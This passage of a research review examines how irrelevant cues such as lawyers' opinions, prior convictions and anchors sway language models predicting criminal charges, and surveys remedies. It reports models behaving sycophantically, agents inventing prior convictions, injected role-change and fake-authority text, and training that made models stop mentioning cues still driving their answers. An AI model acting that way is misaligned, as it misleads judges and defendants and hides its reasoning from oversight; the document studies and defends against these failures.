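| GPT-5 | 100% | No | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| o4-mini | 79% | No | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | Yes | Yes |
| Federal judges | 52% | Not clearly | Not clearly |
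| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Yes | No |

Sympathy had no significant effect on any of the eight models, including the two that applied the law less accurately than the judges. GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, probably because it applied the law of the state where both people lived, regardless of what the court's own law required.

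#### Is strict rule-following better judging?

Posner and Saran doubt that every departure from the expected answer was a mistake. The South Dakota standard leaves room for judgment, and one judge gave sensible reasons for choosing Kansas, where the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place. Other judges may have misread which state the injured woman lived in.

Some judges may also have wanted to do justice. Only 31% of the judges applied the cap, although the expected answer required it for 46% of them. The shortfall was 17 percentage points under the standard and 8 under the rule, as one would expect if judges disliked the cap and the standard gave them more freedom to avoid it. GPT-4o and the two Llama models also tended to avoid the cap. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which Posner noted that law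 students apply the law as rigidly as AI does and asked whether his audience would want them to be judges.

This objection is weaker for charge prediction. A judge who avoids a cap may be protecting an injured person from an unfair rule, but a model that calls Zhao's theft a fraud because a lawyer said so protects nobody. Even someone who thinks judges should sometimes depart from the law would want a model to ignore the lawyer's statement.

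### A dice test for a model

In autumn 2026, Imperatrice and colleagues adapted the dice experiment for Jev, the model that returns a probability for each possible answer. The prompt gave the sum of two dice and then described a shoplifting case. Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months after a roll of 3 and 6.55 months after a roll of 9. The 0.30-month difference is 5% of the six-point gap between the rolls, compared with 42% for the junior lawyers.

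Jev had an easier task than the lawyers, so its apparent resistance, about eight times theirs, may be overstated. The lawyers wrote the number down as the prosecutor's demand and judged whether it was reasonable, whereas Jev only read that two dice had landed on it. Jev also could choose only sentences of three to nine months, while the lawyers' sentences ranged from one to 12 months.

Jev's answers were also uncertain, with average confidence never above 17.6% on a scale where 100% means complete certainty. If Jev had assigned equal probability to every point on an evenly spaced scale, its average sentence would have been six months, which is close to what it returned. Its stable answers may therefore partly reflect uncertainty. The average sentence fell slightly as the roll rose from 2 to 4 and generally increased only from 5 onwards. With 500 responses for each roll, the difference between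 rolls of 3 and 9 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The irrelevant dice did influence Jev, but it is unclear whether they would influence it less than people in the same test.

### Victims and prestige

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models for two biases and compared them with published results for people. The models were DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of ChatGPT 5. The biases were the virtuous victim effect, a tendency to think better of people because someone has harmed them, and the halo effect, in which one impressive quality affects unrelated judgments.

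| Change to the story | Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad | Rise in the student's moral rating, out of 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| The employer accused of discrimination is prestigious | Compensation compared with an ordinary employer | 3 times | 1.6 to 3 times |
| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Extra time in prison | 8 months | −3 to 13 months |
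| The expert witness comes from Ohio State, not Yale | Rise in the likelihood of a death sentence, out of 10 | 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

The models generally favoured victims more than people did and gave less weight to prestige. These averages are unreliable because they come from about ten valid answers per version. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards against the employer ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers in the last two tests. Liu also altered the original stories to keep the models from recognising them, so the people and the models read different cases.

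In another test, about sexual assault, two models gave a woman the highest possible moral rating even when nothing had happened to her. Their ratings could not rise when she was a victim, so the lack of a difference is not evidence that they were unbiased.

The small effect of the expert's university doesn't show that models resist authority, because the expert gave the same opinion in both versions. A model could have followed that opinion completely each time and shown no difference. Mammen and colleagues found much larger effects of a speaker's rank, but they compared a student with a senior lawyer, who differ far more in status than two well-known universities do.

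### Models as jurors

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated a mock trial that Fraser and colleagues had run with people. The defendant was accused of sexual assault by either one person or five. His race, his job and the delay before the accusation also varied. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 2,304 responses in total.

The models gave slightly higher estimates of the probability of guilt than people did, averaging about 64% compared with about 59%, but they convicted in only 21% of responses, compared with 49% for people. The models seem to have had a higher threshold for convicting.

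Having five accusers instead of one multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by 18.16. Each version made up half of the responses and the overall conviction rate was 21%, so the rate must have been roughly 3% with one accuser and 39% with five, or about 12 times as high. Sun and colleagues describe conviction as 18 times more likely, which treats the odds as probabilities. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised its estimate of guilt the most, although Sun and colleagues had expected it to be the least biased.

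This is the closest thing in the simulated-juror studies to a prior-crime sentence, but giving weight to the extra accusers is not clearly an error. Several people who independently describe similar assaults can support one another's evidence, and an English court might well admit it for that reason. People also convicted more often when there were five accusers, but without a comparable measure of how much more often, we can't tell whether the models were swayed more.

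The models were also harsher towards a dentist than a landscaper, and towards a man whose accuser had come forward after five years rather than 35. Neither detail had a robust effect on people. Both the models and people were harsher towards white defendants. With more than 2,000 responses, even a weak influence can be statistically significant, so an effect detected only in the models may also exist in people.

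Wu gave simulated jurors backgrounds and political views. They were generally harsher towards defendants from opposite backgrounds and more lenient towards those like themselves, and this similarity or difference had a stronger effect than other single factors. A juror's ideology also strongly affected how severe the verdict was. Wu notes that human jurors show similar patterns. But Wu prompted the models to imitate particular kinds of people, so the results may show how well the models play a biased person rather than how biased they are when asked to apply the law.

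Most of the simulated verdicts stayed the same when a defendant's statement was added, and Wu compares this with a study in which 66% to 75% of human jurors kept their first impression. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the people and the models judged different cases. The jurors also remembered their first impressions, whereas the models decided the case with and without the statement as separate tasks.

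### Why a model can ignore sympathy and still follow an opinion

Sympathy for the driver in the accident case could affect the choice of law only indirectly. A model would have to favour the driver, recognise that the driver wants to pay less, connect this with the Kansas cap, and then choose Kansas even if the court's own rule pointed to Nebraska. The statement "A lawyer thought that Kansas law applies" gives an answer directly, so none of those steps are needed. Models can shift towards an option merely because a slot machine has landed on it, but a driver's kindness to a sick aunt doesn't single out an option.

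The difference may also come from the models' training data. Judges rarely write that they ruled for someone out of sympathy, and Posner and Saran suggest that models have absorbed this "official story" of how courts decide. But judges constantly quote and follow other people's views of the law, especially those of higher courts. A model that has learned to reason as judges do in published judgments could therefore dismiss sympathy as irrelevant and still give weight to "A judge thought that Zhao committed fraud".

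In the accident case, the judges and the models read two opinions that named an answer, one memorandum arguing for Kansas law and another arguing for Nebraska law. Because the memoranda disagreed, neither option stood out. Both also gave reasons, which the reader could check against the cited cases. GPT-5's perfect score therefore doesn't show that it would resist a single opinion given without reasons. A simple test would be to add "A colleague thought that Kansas law applies" to half of the runs.

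Cues that don't include an answer can still influence a model, as the defendant's race and job did in the mock trial. The statement about a prior crime is an intermediate case, because it includes a charge but no claim that the charge fits the present facts.

The best recent models seem less swayed by sympathy than judges, who responded to it in the war crimes case. There is still no such comparison for quoted opinions.

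### What a fair comparison would need

Effects on prison terms are a poor guide to effects on charges. A heckler's shout might lead a judge to add two months to a sentence but never to change the charge.

Researchers also cannot measure a flip rate for individual people in the usual way, because a lawyer who sees the bracelet case again with an opinion added will remember the first answer and may guess the purpose of the test. The experiments on judges therefore gave each version to different people and compared the groups. A fair comparison would likewise measure how the models' overall share of "fraud" answers differs with and without the opinion.

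Repeated answers from a model are also not equivalent to answers from many people. Posner and Saran compare them to different responses from the same individual. In the mock trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates of guilt had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 22 to 32 for people, but this only shows that the model was consistent with itself. If the model is biased, a court that used it for every case would repeat its errors in the same direction, whereas different judges' errors may partly cancel out over many cases.

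The judges in the accident case also had only 50 minutes, while GPT-5 had no deadline. In a real court, they would have had more time and the help of clerks and colleagues. A model that does better than judges under these conditions may not do better than an ordinary court.

The most useful experiment would give clear theft and fraud cases to Chinese criminal judges and to current models, with the same sentences added to the case descriptions for both. It would need more judges than most studies recruit. Suppose 5% of judges choose the wrong charge when the case quotes no opinion and 15% do when it quotes one. Researchers would need about 140 judges for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. That is more than twice the number who took part in the accident experiment in total.

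## What reduces the effect?

Keeping an irrelevant sentence from the model that chooses the charge looks more promising than telling the model to disregard it, but the evidence for this comes from tasks outside criminal law. Remedies tested on Chinese criminal cases gave mixed results, and nobody appears to have published separate results for sentences that quote opinions or mention prior crimes.

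### Statutes, reasoning steps and worked examples

Hu and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. The first supplied the article of the criminal law closest to the facts. The second told the model to reason step by step through the four elements of a crime. The third added two typical cases, one for the correct charge and one for a similar charge.

The published results exclude GPT-3.5 and cover only one kind of perturbation, in which elements of a confusable charge were added to the facts. The table shows the share of accuracy each model lost when those elements came from the text of the law.

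| Model | No remedy | Article supplied | Step-by-step reasoning | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 31.3% | 15.8% | 33.4% | 3.2% |
| ChatGLM3 | 12.3% | 5.4% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| LLaMA3 | 36.7% | 12.6% | 33.7% | 33.1% |
| Farui | 12.1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 27.3% |

Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the added elements came from the facts of other cases. Supplying the article of law reduced the loss in seven of the eight comparisons, worked examples reduced it in six, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it in three.

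The paper's summaries of these results conflict. According to the caption, the remedies make the models more robust, but according to the discussion, step-by-step reasoning may make them less robust and examples cannot improve robustness. The results support the discussion's conclusion about step-by-step reasoning but not the one about examples, which produced both the largest improvement (Baichuan2) and the largest deterioration (Farui). Hu and colleagues suggest that models focus too much on the details of the sample cases. A sample case about the confusable charge also draws attention to that charge again, which may mislead some models.

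The published losses are also hard to interpret without the underlying accuracy scores. If the examples lowered a model's accuracy on the original cases, its loss under the perturbation could shrink without the model becoming any better at resisting it.

Giving a model the relevant article of law has a clearer benefit, because the model can compare the facts with the legal test instead of relying on memory. In a separate experiment, adding the article for the right charge raised the accuracy of all five models on the original cases. LLaMA3's accuracy rose from 0.679 to 0.834. But adding the article for a charge easily confused with the right one lowered LLaMA3's accuracy to 0.471, so the benefit depends on retrieving the right article.

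A system that searches for articles using the whole case file could easily fetch the wrong one. The sentence "A lawyer thought that Zhao committed fraud" might make it retrieve Article 266, on fraud, which would give the model a second misleading cue. Supplying the articles for all the possible charges would be safer, and the only drawback would be a longer prompt, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

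Chen and colleagues later tried step-by-step reasoning and worked examples on GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. Neither made much difference to how often misleading additions changed its answers (see the figures in the next part).

### Checking the legal conditions with a solver

LexGuard, the legal reasoning system that Chen and colleagues built, does not let a language model make the final choice of law. It works as follows:

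1. A language model translates articles of the Criminal Law into formal conditions. Automatic checks then look for rules that are badly formed or contradictory, or that give the wrong result in known cases.
2. Two agents, each a language model with its own instructions, read the case. One acts as a prosecutor and the other as a defence lawyer, and each extracts facts and proposes articles.
3. Another call to the model fits the facts into fixed fields, such as the actor, the act, the intention and the amount.
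4. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold together, tests each proposed article against those fields. If the agents' facts conflict, the solver identifies the conflict and the system re-examines the facts.
5. A language model writes up the result, with instructions not to analyse the case again.

For ordinary theft in the lowest sentencing band, a simplified rule might be:

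person **and** another's property **and** taken without the holder giving it up **and** intent to keep it **and** 1,000 ≤ value < 30,000 ⇒ 0 ≤ months in prison ≤ 36.

Zhao's case meets all of these conditions, since the bracelet was worth 12,000 yuan. The rule for fraud would require a deceived person to have given up the property. The assistant never gave it up, so the solver would reject fraud even if an agent had proposed it.

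A lawyer's opinion cannot affect this step because the rules have no variable for it. Chen and colleagues exclude every legally irrelevant attribute from the conditions, so the solver must select the same articles for two cases that differ only in such attributes. An earlier crime can still count where the law makes it relevant. A separate rule for recidivism, based on Article 65, has fields for the type of the earlier sentence and the time since it ended, so Zhao's record could lengthen the sentence without changing the charge from theft to fraud.

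This guarantee applies only after the facts have been entered in their fields. The agents read the whole case, including any opinions in it. If the lawyer's view led an agent to record that the assistant had given up the bracelet, the solver would correctly derive fraud from a false fact. The model is also instructed to choose the most reasonable default when information for a field is missing, so a lawyer's opinion could influence that choice.

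Chen and colleagues' worked example contains a mistake of this kind. A man sold two grams of methamphetamine, and the case description mentions earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment but no conviction. Both agents still reported earlier convictions. The solver then applied Article 65, and the final judgment called the man a recidivist who deserved heavier punishment. The agents also reported his arrest as a voluntary surrender, which counted in his favour. Neither error changed the charge of drug trafficking, but the reasoning about the sentence relied on both.

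#### How well did LexGuard resist misleading additions?

The table compares LexGuard, which uses GPT-5.2, with GPT-5.2 alone and with the two prompting methods. The misleading additions were invented legal authorities, demands for a particular verdict, attempts to give the model a different role, or imitations of the expected output.

| System | Right answers that turned wrong | Answers that stayed the same | Right both times |
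|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.3% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2, step-by-step reasoning | 54.2% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2, worked examples | 53.6% | 7.4% | 2.4% |
| LexGuard | 49.9% | 26.0% | 15.7% |

The first column is a weak basis for comparison because the systems seldom got the original cases right. If the first and last columns cover the same cases, GPT-5.2 on its own got only 2% of the originals right, and LexGuard got 31%. An answer counts as right only if it lists every correct article and no others, and cases in one of the main collections have between four and five correct articles on average.

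A breakdown of LexGuard's results shows even lower accuracy on the original cases. LexGuard was right on about 5% to 11% of them, and there were only 30 to 38 pairs of original and altered cases for each combination of addition type and case collection. The reported percentages imply that it got 26 original cases right in total, then got 17 of those (65%) wrong after they were altered. That doesn't match the 49.9% in the summary, so the two figures probably come from different cases or different scoring.

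The rise in unchanged answers from 6% to 26% is more convincing, since it doesn't depend on which answers were right. Even so, LexGuard changed about three-quarters of its answers. Some of those changes may have been random, because a long list of articles can easily vary from one attempt to the next. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the answers changed when they repeated the original prompt.

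When changes to the facts altered the right answer, LexGuard scored 0.84 for updating its prediction, compared with 0.74 for GPT-5.2 alone, so its greater stability did not come simply from ignoring new facts. When it had to choose between similar articles of law, its selection was exactly right in 88.7% of cases, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.2 alone. This is the part of the evaluation closest to choosing between theft and fraud, but it included no added opinions or criminal records.

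The solver seems to improve accuracy a great deal. LexGuard scored 79.0 out of 100 for finding the articles on specific crimes, but 61.0 without the solver. GPT-5.2 alone scored 69.9, which suggests that arguing agents can do more harm than good when nothing checks their proposals. The test used unaltered cases, so it doesn't show how much the solver helps against misleading text.

LexGuard needs about ten calls to a language model per case, which took 107 seconds and cost about eight US cents. The legal work of checking the formal rules and keeping them up to date is probably a larger burden. Some laws are also hard to express as formal rules. For example, a rule that excuses conduct whose circumstances are "significantly minor" requires a judgment that a yes-or-no condition cannot capture.

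### Telling a model to ignore information

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction such as "Disregard any opinions about the charge," but language models often remain influenced by the opinions after reading it. Mock jurors likewise remained influenced by inadmissible evidence after the judge told them to disregard it.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model on 65 decisions about loans, promotions and similar matters. It varied the race and gender of the person concerned and compared each answer with the model's answer when the prompt left out both details. The table shows the average gap between the two answers in log-odds, where a gap of 0.69 means that the odds of a "yes" doubled or halved.

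| Prompt that mentions race and gender | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only this redacted version, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from those they gave without the information, although differences between groups generally became smaller. These differences were no longer statistically significant when the prompt also contained a redacted version. But the answers changed in other ways, such as a greater tendency to answer "yes" for everyone. The extra instruction itself may have caused part of the shift.

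Instructions can also overcorrect. In another experiment, Christian and Mazor gave the models both sides of 60 disputes and identified one side as the user's. GPT-4.1 normally favoured the user, but when told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other side. A model warned about a lawyer's opinion that a case is fraud could similarly avoid answering "fraud" even when the facts show it.

Such instructions have a modest effect on more recent models. Jhang told models how a situation had turned out and asked how likely that outcome would have seemed beforehand. Telling them to set the outcome aside lowered the estimates by 3.9 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.9 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high reasoning setting. With the instruction, both models gave the outcome a slightly lower probability than they had before learning of it, which may be another case of overcorrection.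 Jhang also cites work by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models remained anchored even when told to ignore the anchor.

An instruction is easy to add and may help a little, but a legal system shouldn't rely on it alone. Detecting overcorrection would also require test cases in which the lawyer is right.

### Withholding the information

Unlike a judge, a language model can answer the question again with no memory of the sentence about the prior conviction or quoted opinion. Christian and Mazor call this self-blinding. They gave each model a tool for sending a rewritten question to a fresh copy of itself, which received only that text.

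When the researchers gave the models a properly redacted question and the fresh copy's answer, both models mostly adopted that answer. Their final decisions were closer to the blind ones than with any of the instructions alone, and no longer significantly favoured any racial or gender group.

The models were much worse at managing the process themselves. Even when told to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if they did not know them, they used the tool in at most 35% of cases. When told to ignore this information, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the questions it rewrote. Some rewrites described the situation but left out the question.

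The first copy could also override the second. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 accepted the blind answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. Christian and Mazor take this as a sign that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A simpler reading is that seeing which side was the user's still influenced it. A designer can prevent overrides by making the blind answer final, although recording attempted ones may provide a useful warning.

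For charge prediction, a clerk or a model could divide the file into the facts of the present case, the defendant's record and other people's opinions. A fresh copy of the model would then choose the charge from the facts alone. If that copy never receives "A lawyer thought that Zhao committed fraud", the sentence cannot affect its choice through anchoring, deference or sycophancy. This requires at least one more call to the model and takes longer.

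However, the model that divides the file still reads the opinion and could slant its summary of the facts to fit it, as LexGuard's agents might. Having the model copy passages word for word instead would reduce this risk. It also has to find indirect references, such as "Zhao was up to the old tricks again", which reveals a criminal record without naming a crime.

#### When filtering removes too much

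A filter that deletes every mention of past conduct would sometimes change the right answer, because some offences, such as picking quarrels, can depend on an earlier crime or penalty. It would also remove the dates a court needs to apply the recidivism rule at sentencing.

Filtering by keyword would be even more dangerous. A program that removed every sentence about deception to keep the word "fraud" from influencing the model could delete the fact that decides the charge, which is that the assistant believed a lie and handed over the property.

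Setting information aside would be better than deleting it. The system could keep the criminal record in a separate field and add it to the facts whenever the law on one of the possible charges mentions it, then add it again for sentencing. The prosecutors' proposed charge would need similar treatment after a guilty plea. The system should never filter out a binding decision of a higher court.

Less drastic methods leave the text in the prompt and change how much weight the model gives it. Highlighting the legally important passages improved smaller models' drafts of defence opinions, and subtracting an "expertise" direction from a model's activations reduced the influence of high-status speakers. Neither gives as much assurance as withholding the text, and the second requires access to the model's internals.

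### Training for the same answer with and without a cue

Consistency training changes the model so that a cue in the prompt no longer affects its answers. In the version that Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe, developers first record the model's answer *y* to a question without the cue. They then train the model to give the same answer when the cue is present, by minimising

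−log P(*y* | question with the cue).

If the model answers "theft" to the original bracelet case, "theft" becomes the training target for the same case with the lawyer's opinion added. Lawyers therefore don't need to label the cases. A second version of the training trains the model's internal activations after the cue to match its activations for the question without the cue.

Irpan and colleagues tested both versions on general-knowledge questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, originally avoided the suggested answer 67.8% of the time. With either version, that rate rose to about 80%, and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, had less room to improve, going from 86.0% to 89.2% with the first version and 86.7% with the second. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to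 89.1% and 87.8%, respectively.

The training answers have to come from the model being trained. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, Gemini's ordinary accuracy fell to 66.4%. A court that switched to a new model would therefore need to generate new training data.

This method also depends on the model's original answer being good. If the model already calls Zhao's theft a fraud, the training teaches it to make that mistake more consistently. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied such methods to models that were already sycophantic. The models became more sycophantic, according to a later summary in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). Developers of a legal system could reduce this risk by training only on cases that the model answers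 correctly without the cue, but they would then need reliable labels after all.

#### Influence that the model stops mentioning

Training a model to repeat its original response can also teach it not to mention the cue. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that after standard consistency training, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B mentioned the cue less often in cases where it had still changed their answer. A judge who read the reasoning would be less likely to learn that the lawyer's opinion had made a difference.

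Their alternative, rate matching, rewards only the final answers. The researchers sample many answers to the question with and without the cue and compare how often each set contains the answer that the cue suggests. If *p* is the rate with the cue and *q* the rate without it, the reward for a single answer is

−(*p* − *q*)(*t* − *p*),

where *t* is 1 if that answer matches the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model answers "fraud" 40% of the time with the lawyer's opinion and 5% of the time without it. Each "fraud" answer then earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and each other answer earns −0.35 × −0.40 = +0.14. The training pushes the rate of "fraud" answers down towards 5% but leaves the model free to discuss the opinion in its reasoning.

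Rate matching reduced the influence of new kinds of cue at least as much as standard training did, and it mostly preserved the models' tendency to mention cues. The exception was GPT-OSS, which mentioned the kind of cue used in training less often than before. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for standard training, but it sampled 256 answers to each.

#### Right cues, wrong cues and the place of the sentence

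Gupta, Zhang and Jin compared four kinds of consistency training on the same data, using two fairly small models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. All four made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but also reduced the influence of right ones by about as much. They also tried using the correct answers to adjust the training targets, but in most cases this only weakened the training.

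Ignoring correct suggestions harms a forecaster but not an adjudicator, which should ignore every bare opinion about the charge. The adjudicator must still take into account an earlier penalty that is part of the offence, and the assistant's decision to hand over the bracelet. Irpan and colleagues warn that their training might teach models to ignore too much. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model trained to ignore prior crimes still recognises recidivism.

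How well the training works also depends on where the cue appears in the prompt. Gupta, Zhang and Jin put every training cue before the question. The training worked well for most cues placed before the answer options but much less well for those placed after them. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. In the original charge-prediction experiment, the added sentences came after the facts but before the options, where the training usually works. But a real user might paste in the lawyer's opinion last, where the training works less well.

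Training with cues in several positions extended the protection to cues at the end of the prompt, but in the larger model it halved the protection against cues at the start. Further training on harmless, unrelated data made all the models more likely to follow cues, including the original models without consistency training. Developers would therefore need to repeat their tests after every update.

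Other training goals may better preserve a model's ability to use good advice. Gupta, Zhang and Jin cite work by Wang and colleagues, who trained models with cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whatever the cue suggested. The models still performed well when the cue was right. A legal version could include relevant and irrelevant records, along with right and wrong opinions, and reward the correct charge in every case. It would need many cases with dependable labels, which is expensive, but the training would reflect the distinctions the law makes.

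### Does legal training help?

Hu and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt is not enough and that models need more legal knowledge from training. Further training on statutes and judgments could make a model less likely to treat a lawyer's opinion as an element of a crime. But it could also make the model give more weight to prior convictions and quoted opinions, because judgments often describe defendants' records and rely on the opinions of higher courts.

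The paper's evidence comes from one legal model, Alibaba Cloud's Farui, which it describes as more robust than the general models. Farui was the most accurate of the five models on the original cases, at 0.849, and lost only 5.1% of that accuracy when a sentence about a prior crime was added. But legal training did not protect it from a professional's opinion. In the column headed "judge", its accuracy fell by 34.6% to 0.555, a larger drop than for any model except LLaMA3. Baichuan2, a general model that was less accurate than Farui on the original cases, scored 0.627 in that column.

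Other legal models give little reason for optimism. Chen and colleagues included two Chinese ones, LexiLaw and DISC-LawLLM, in their accuracy tests. On a collection of ordinary cases, the two models scored 48.8 and 69.3 out of 100 for finding the articles on specific crimes, compared with 75.5 for GPT-5.2. When the models had to treat each defendant separately, the legal models scored 2.2 and 1.0, and GPT-5.2 scored 76.5. Scores that low suggest that the legal models often failed to produce usable answers. Lawyer-LLaMA's results are also discouraging, because its accuracy fell sharply on defendants described as pretty.

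None of these comparisons isolates the effect of legal training, because the models also differ in size, age and general ability. A fair test would compare one model with a copy trained further on legal texts, using the same cases with and without the added sentences. Until someone does that, a strong general model with the relevant articles in its prompt seems a better starting point than a weaker legal model.

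### An order of steps for a charge-prediction system

The changes below start with those that take little effort and are easy to inspect, and end with retraining. No published experiment has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether the system applies the law or forecasts the court's decision, and list the rules that make a record or an opinion relevant. | Inferred from the law |
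| 2. Divide the file into facts, record and opinions by copying the text. Return to the facts any record that the law on a possible charge mentions. | Inferred |
| 3. Supply the articles for all the possible charges. | Partly tested: supplying the closest article usually helped against added elements of another crime |
| 4. Have a fresh copy of the model choose the charge from the facts and articles, and do not let the first copy override it. | Withholding tested on decisions outside criminal law; its use for charges and the ban on overrides inferred |
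| 5. Have a lawyer or a solver check each element of the charge against the original text. | Solver tested on Chinese cases, but not separately against opinions or prior crimes; the lawyer's check inferred |
| 6. Ask for the charge again using the whole file, several times if the answers vary, and refer any disagreement to a lawyer. | Inferred |
| 7. Bring back the full record, with dates and penalties, for sentencing. | Inferred from the law |
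| 8. If errors persist, retrain the model and test it with right and wrong opinions, relevant and irrelevant records, and several positions. | Training tested on general multiple-choice questions; its use for charges inferred |

A disagreement at step 6 doesn't show which answer is wrong. If the whole file produces "fraud" and the filtered facts produce "theft", the lawyer's opinion may have influenced the model's answer, or the filter may have removed the sentence in which the assistant agreed to give up the bracelet. The reviewer should therefore have the original file as well as the two answers, and look first at the passages the filter removed.
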